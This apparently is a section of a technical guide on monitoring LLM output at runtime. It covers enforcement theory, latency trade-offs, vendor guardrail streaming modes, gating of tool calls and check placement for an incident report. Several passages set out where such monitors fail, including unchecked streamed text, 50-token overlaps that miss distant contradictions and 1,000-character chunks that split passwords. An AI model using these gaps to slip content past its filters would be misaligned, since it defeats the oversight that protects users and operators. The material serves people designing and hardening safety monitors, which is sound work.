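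*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) distinguishes monitors that only report violations, monitors that respond afterwards to limit the damage, and monitors that prevent violations. Once the user has the text, a check can no longer prevent a violation, but it can still alert a reviewer, remove a message or correct a claim. It can also take as long as it needs, so it is suitable for reading sources carefully or for comparing many answers, as in the example of the bank's chatbot.

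### What a monitor can enforce by stopping, and by holding text back

Stopping a model can enforce different requirements from holding back its text. Computer security researchers worked out the difference for programs that monitor other programs.

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered monitors that watch a program's steps and can only terminate it. He showed that they can enforce only safety properties, in the sense that Lamport gave the term. The argument goes like this:

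1. The monitor watches a single run, so the rule has to judge each run by itself.
2. The run may end at any moment, and the monitor doesn't know what would come next. If the run so far is unacceptable as it stands, the monitor has to stop it, even if a later step would have put it right.
3. The monitor has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

This is consistent with the earlier result that every requirement on complete outputs is a safety property once the end-of-output token counts as text, because that result assumes that nobody uses the text before the token arrives. When a product streams, the user already has everything written so far, so any prefix may turn out to be the final text. A monitor that can only stop the stream can enforce "the answer contains no telephone number", because cutting off an acceptable answer never adds a number. But it can't enforce "every opening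 bracket has a partner", because it has to show `(` before the model has written `)`, and the model may stop there.

In 2005, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied monitors that can also suppress a program's actions and insert actions of their own. They call such a monitor an edit automaton. It can hold back steps while their validity is uncertain, then release them together once the whole sequence is valid. Suppose a model writes `()(()` and then ends its output:

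| Written so far | Monitor that can only stop shows | Edit automaton shows |
|---|---|---|
| `(` | `(` | nothing |
| `()` | `()` | `()` |
| `()(` | `()(` | `()` |
| `()((` | `()((` | `()` |
| `()(()` | `()(()` | `()` |
| end of output | `()(()`, which is unbalanced | `()`, which is balanced |

In this run, the first monitor could have avoided the unbalanced result by stopping the output before the third bracket. But the model may stop right after any opening bracket, so to guarantee that no output ends unbalanced, the monitor must block the first opening bracket. That would also block every valid output except an empty one.

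If every run ends, an edit automaton can enforce any property that a program can test on finished runs, as long as showing nothing counts as valid. Ligatti and colleagues require such a monitor to be sound, meaning that it releases only valid sequences, and transparent, meaning that it releases valid sequences unchanged. Neither condition limits how long the monitor may take, so a monitor that shows a valid answer half a minute late still satisfies both.

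The delay depends on how often the text so far is valid. A string of brackets may balance every few characters, but a JSON object is valid only at its last bracket, so the monitor has to hold all of it. If the format is a series of small JSON objects, one per line, the monitor can release each line when it is complete. Ligatti and colleagues compare this kind of rule to database transactions, which may be invalid partway through but have to be valid at the end.

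They also describe a rule that an edit automaton can't enforce on endless runs: a program must eventually close every resource it opens. If the program always opens a new resource before closing the last one, the sequence so far is never valid, so the monitor never releases anything. Forward references in a document can have a similar effect. If E1 refers to E2, E2 refers to E3, and so on, some reference is unresolved until the last entry arrives, and a strict monitor holds the whole list until then.

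A deadline can let a checker detect a missing item before the output ends. Schneider notes that a monitor can't enforce "nobody waits forever for a resource" by stopping the program, but can enforce a maximum waiting time. Similarly, a format could require each footnote to be complete within 300 tokens of its marker. At 50 tokens a second, the checker could then pass or fail each marker within 6 seconds of its appearance.

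### How long the user waits

If a product holds *b* tokens, the model writes *v* tokens a second and a check takes *c* seconds, the first token in each block waits about *b*/*v* + *c* seconds. This table uses 1,500 tokens, 50 tokens a second and a check that takes 0.2 seconds:

| Text held at a time | Time to write it | First text appears after | Last text appears, if the model pauses for checks | Last text appears, if checks overlap with writing |
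|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-token sentence | 0.4 s | 0.6 s | 45 s | 30.2 s |
| 200-token block | 4 s | 4.2 s | 31.6 s | 30.2 s |
| Complete output | 30 s | 30.2 s | 30.2 s | 30.2 s |

With 20-token sentences there are 75 checks, which add 15 seconds if the model waits for each one. If the checker works on one sentence while the model writes the next, as SentGuard does, only the last check adds to the total.

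This works only if a check takes no longer than the model needs to write the next unit. If each check on a 20-token sentence takes 0.6 seconds, the checker falls another 0.2 seconds behind with every sentence, and the last text appears after 45.4 seconds. Two copies of the checker, taking alternate sentences, would bring that down to 30.6 seconds but would require a second processor. Checking larger blocks would also solve the problem, but the first text would appear later.

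People read much more slowly than these models write. Someone who reads 240 words a minute gets through about five tokens a second, so a 200-token block takes nearly 40 seconds to read, while the next block arrives after four seconds. For this reader, only the wait for the first block matters. A product can therefore make the first block a single sentence and later blocks longer, which keeps the first wait short and allows fewer checks, each with more context. A program that parses the answer has to wait for the last block, so it gains nothing from a quick first one.

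A final check can add much more to the wait than its own running time, because a failed output has to be repaired or replaced. If 30% of outputs fail and the model starts again each time, the average wait rises from 30 seconds to about 43, and 9% of users wait for at least three attempts, or 90 seconds. The user doesn't see the failed attempts, whereas a product that streams has to replace text the user may already be reading.

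### How much the user sees before a verdict

If a product shows each token as it is generated and runs a check after every 200, a violation at the start of a block stays on the screen for at least 4 seconds before the check begins. If the check takes 0.2 seconds, another 10 tokens appear before it finishes, for a total of 210 tokens, or about 160 words.

The user may have read very little of the text already on screen. At 50 tokens a second, a violation at token 1,000 appears after 20 seconds, when someone reading at five tokens a second has reached only about token 100. If the product removes the passage within a few seconds, this reader never reaches it. But they can read a violation in the first sentence before the product removes it. Removal also doesn't help if someone skips ahead, or if another program receives the raw stream.

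### Vendors' settings

Several vendors offer a choice between holding output until it has been checked and showing it to users before the check finishes. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, Amazon Web Services' *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* and Microsoft's *Content streaming* describe the settings.

| Product | Default | Alternative |
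|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails, with streaming checks on | sends each block, then checks it | checks each block, then sends it |
| Amazon Bedrock | synchronous: checks each part before sending it | asynchronous: sends text at once and blocks the rest after a violation |
| OpenAI Guardrails library | finishes all checks before showing anything | streams the output and checks it at the same time |
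| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI | holds text in a buffer until it passes | sends text at once and reports violations later |

Only NVIDIA's default setting sends text before checking it. It checks the text in blocks of 200 tokens, with 50 tokens carried over from the previous block for context. If a check fails, the stream ends with an error message, but the user keeps everything already sent.

In the sequence NVIDIA documents, the buffer fills before the product sends anything, whether the developer chooses to check each block before or after sending it. At 50 tokens a second, a user with the default settings would wait 4 seconds for the first 200-token block and receive it unchecked. Checking first would add only the time the check takes, so a developer would shorten the wait more by using smaller blocks than by delaying the check. NVIDIA's suggested low-latency settings use 50-token blocks,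 which take 1 second to write, while its "safety-first" settings use 300-token blocks and check them before release.

Even checking each block before the user sees it doesn't always prevent exposure. Suppose a block ends with the first eight digits of a customer's card number. The block passes, and the user sees those digits. The next check includes them as context and detects the full number, but it can hold back only the remaining digits. To avoid this, the product would have to hold back the last few tokens of each block until the next block passes.

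Amazon Bedrock can replace sensitive information, such as a telephone number, with a placeholder, but not in asynchronous mode. This fits the theory, since a monitor can alter only text it hasn't yet released.

In Microsoft's asynchronous mode, the product reports a violation within about 1,000 characters of the offending text (about 250 tokens, or 5 seconds of generation). The stream also includes `check_offset`, a number that shows how much of the text the filter has fully checked. An application could use it to mark later text as provisional, or to disable its "copy" button until the check catches up. Microsoft recommends this mode for uses such as internal tools and creative writing, and only if the application can remove text it has already displayed.

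Developers may switch filter modes for reasons unrelated to risk. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for the AI SDK software toolkit, addresses the complaint that Azure's streaming is slow and arrives "in big chunks". It lists a fix reported by users, which is to select the asynchronous filter. Developers who do this to speed up an application also let unchecked text reach its users.

The application also has to handle interrupted answers. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that when a classifier stops a response from Claude partway through, the stream ends with the stop reason "refusal". The application then has to remove or rephrase the refused turn, or clear the conversation, because otherwise the refusals continue. The interrupted response counts as a successful request, so a developer who monitors only error rates won't notice it.

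### What an overlap of 50 tokens leaves out

With NVIDIA's default sizes, the second check covers tokens 151 to 400, of which the last 200 are new. For a 1,500-token answer, the eight checks read 1,850 tokens in total. Rereading the whole prefix at each check would raise the total to 7,100.

The saving limits which mistakes a check can find. Suppose a sentence at token 100 states that engineers replaced a disk on Monday, and a sentence at token 600 states that the same disk failed on Tuesday. The check that covers token 600 starts at token 351, so no check includes both sentences. Each sentence is acceptable alone, so the checks miss the contradiction.

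Two tokens are certain to appear in the same check only if they are at most 50 apart. If the distance *d* is between 50 and 250 tokens, whether they share a check depends on where the blocks begin, and the chance is (250 − *d*)/200. Tokens 150 apart share a check half the time, and tokens 500 apart never do, however good the classifier is.

A larger overlap would catch more but require more reading. To catch the contradictions about geography in *Lost in Stories*, which were typically thousands of words apart, the overlap would have to cover most of the story. A final check on the whole text, or a running record of its facts, is more practical for these. Short overlaps are better suited to insults, leaked passwords and other violations recognisable from a few sentences.

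### When to scan generated code

Very frequent checks can overload the checking service. According to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations*, Amazon Bedrock runs its guardrails after every 50 characters by default, or about four times a second at 50 tokens a second. AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* gives a scenario in which 15 developers each generate a typical function of 5,000 characters. Each function triggers 100 checks, for a total of 1,500, so the service starts rejecting requests and code generation stalls halfway through.

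At 50 tokens a second, each function would take about 25 seconds to write, and the load would be about 60 checks a second. AWS's figure of 1,500 checks a second would be right only if each function took one second to write. Writing speed doesn't change the number of checks per function or the charge. AWS counts text in units of 1,000 characters, separately for each type of safeguard, and a shorter piece uses a whole unit. With three safeguards, checking a function every 50 characters uses 300 units, while checking it every 1,000 characters uses 15. But at 50 tokens a second, a 1,000-character piece takes 5 seconds to write, compared with a quarter of a second for a 50-character piece.

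For code, AWS recommends not scanning continuously at all. It compares the better approach to a pre-commit hook, a script that tests code when a programmer tries to add it to a shared project, and not after every line. AWS would check at these points:

- when a user's request arrives;
- when the model has finished its code;
- when a program is about to save the code to a file or add it to a project;
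- when a model working as an agent is about to use a tool that writes files or runs code.

AWS would skip checking the model's intermediate reasoning because it hasn't yet reached anyone it could harm. But if the product shows it to users, the reasoning needs the same checks as the answer.

The advice suits code well, since a half-written function does nothing until someone saves or runs it. But AWS's sample program doesn't quite follow it. The program cuts each finished file into 1,000-character pieces and checks them one at a time, with no overlap. If a 40-character password falls across a cut, neither piece contains all of it. A password at a random place in a long file would be split this way about 4% of the time. An overlap of at least 39 characters would ensure that some piece contains the whole password.

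### Actions that nobody can undo

When a model uses a tool, it writes a call, usually the tool's name and some arguments in JSON, and the surrounding program carries out the action. The text around the call can stream normally, because the product can still remove it from the screen. But the program has to wait to run the call until it is complete and has passed every check, because an action such as sending an email can't be undone.

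A check on a tool call should wait until the call is complete, because an argument's meaning can change as the model writes it. The path of a folder to delete may start as `/data` and end as `/data/old`. The wait is usually short. At 50 tokens a second, a 60-token call takes 1.2 seconds to write, and a half-second check brings the total to 1.7 seconds. The model should also report an action only after it has happened. If "I've sent the email" streams before the call and a check then blocks the call, the user has read something false.

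Some rules depend on the order of calls. In Schneider's example, a program may not send a message after it has read a file. A monitor needs only two states to enforce this, "no file read" and "file read", and it can allow or block each call before it runs, without information about later calls. The rule is stricter than necessary because it also blocks messages unrelated to the file. That is hard to avoid, since the absence of leaks is a hyperproperty, like the rule for the bank's chatbot. Checking it requires comparing runs, and a monitor observes only one.

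Actions are harder to hold back than text. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it. Suppose a travel assistant has to book both a flight and a hotel, or neither. If the model can write both calls in advance, the program can hold the first until the second has passed its check. If the model needs the flight's confirmation before it can choose the hotel dates, the program has to book the flight while the hotel is still uncertain.

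In such cases, the developer can look for a reversible version of the action, such as a provisional booking, a draft email or an uncommitted database transaction. Delay can also change what an action does. If a program holds an order for ten seconds, the price may rise, so the program has to check it again before buying.

A program can also ask a person before acting. AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026) reports on a new check that considers earlier parts of a conversation. When the check runs before a tool call, the application can stop the call, ask the user to confirm it, or only log it, though logging alone won't prevent an action that can't be undone.

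### The incident report, check by check

Suppose a long incident report has 1,200 tokens of entries and 300 tokens of summary, and that the program has the invoices before the model starts. The checks could go in these places:

| Requirement | Position | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | inside sampling | the mask blocks the token |
| No duplicate identifier | inside sampling, at the closing quotation mark | the mask blocks the quotation mark, so the model has to extend the identifier |
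| No circular dependency | at the end of each entry | the decoder goes back to the start of the entry |
| Cost matches the invoice | at the end of each entry | the program inserts the invoiced amount |
| No reference to a missing entry | inside sampling, at the bracket that closes the list | the mask blocks the bracket until the model writes the entry |
| No unused entry | at the bracket that closes the list | the program asks the model to remove the entry or correct the dependencies |
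| Total equals the sum of the costs | no check | the program adds up the costs and writes the total itself |
| Summary names every identifier | at the end of the summary | the model rewrites the summary |
| Summary explains every action | on the complete output, before release | the model rewrites the summary |
| All formal rules, tested by an independent validator | on the complete output, before release | the program withholds the report and returns the errors |
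| Summary makes sense to managers | after release, on a sample of reports | the developers correct the report and improve the classifier |

A checker could enforce more of these rules with masks, but that isn't always wise. Identifiers are only labels, so little is lost if a mask turns a second `E1` into `E12`. Masking dependencies is riskier because they state what happened. If a mask kept the list open until every entry was used, the model could satisfy it by listing an unused entry as a dependency of a repair that didn't need it. An error message would let the model remove the entry instead.

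The mask for missing entries carries some of the same risk. If the model mistakenly writes `E22` instead of `E2`, blocking the bracket forces it to invent an entry for `E22`. The program should record each time the mask blocks the bracket so that the final check can examine those entries more closely.

The model finishes the entries after 24 seconds and the summary after 30. If the final checks take 1 second, the report is ready after 31. If only the summary fails, writing and checking a new one takes another 7 seconds, for a total of 38. Starting the whole report again would bring the total to 62.

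A product could show each entry as soon as it is finished. At 40 tokens per entry, the first would appear after 0.8 seconds. But until the list closes, any entry could still turn out to be unused, so a strict monitor would release nothing for 24 seconds. Instead of waiting, the product can label the entries as provisional and remove the label when the report passes.

Suppose the program also closes the incident and pays the suppliers. A manager can start reading the provisional entries in the first second, but the payments have to wait until the output passes the last check before release.
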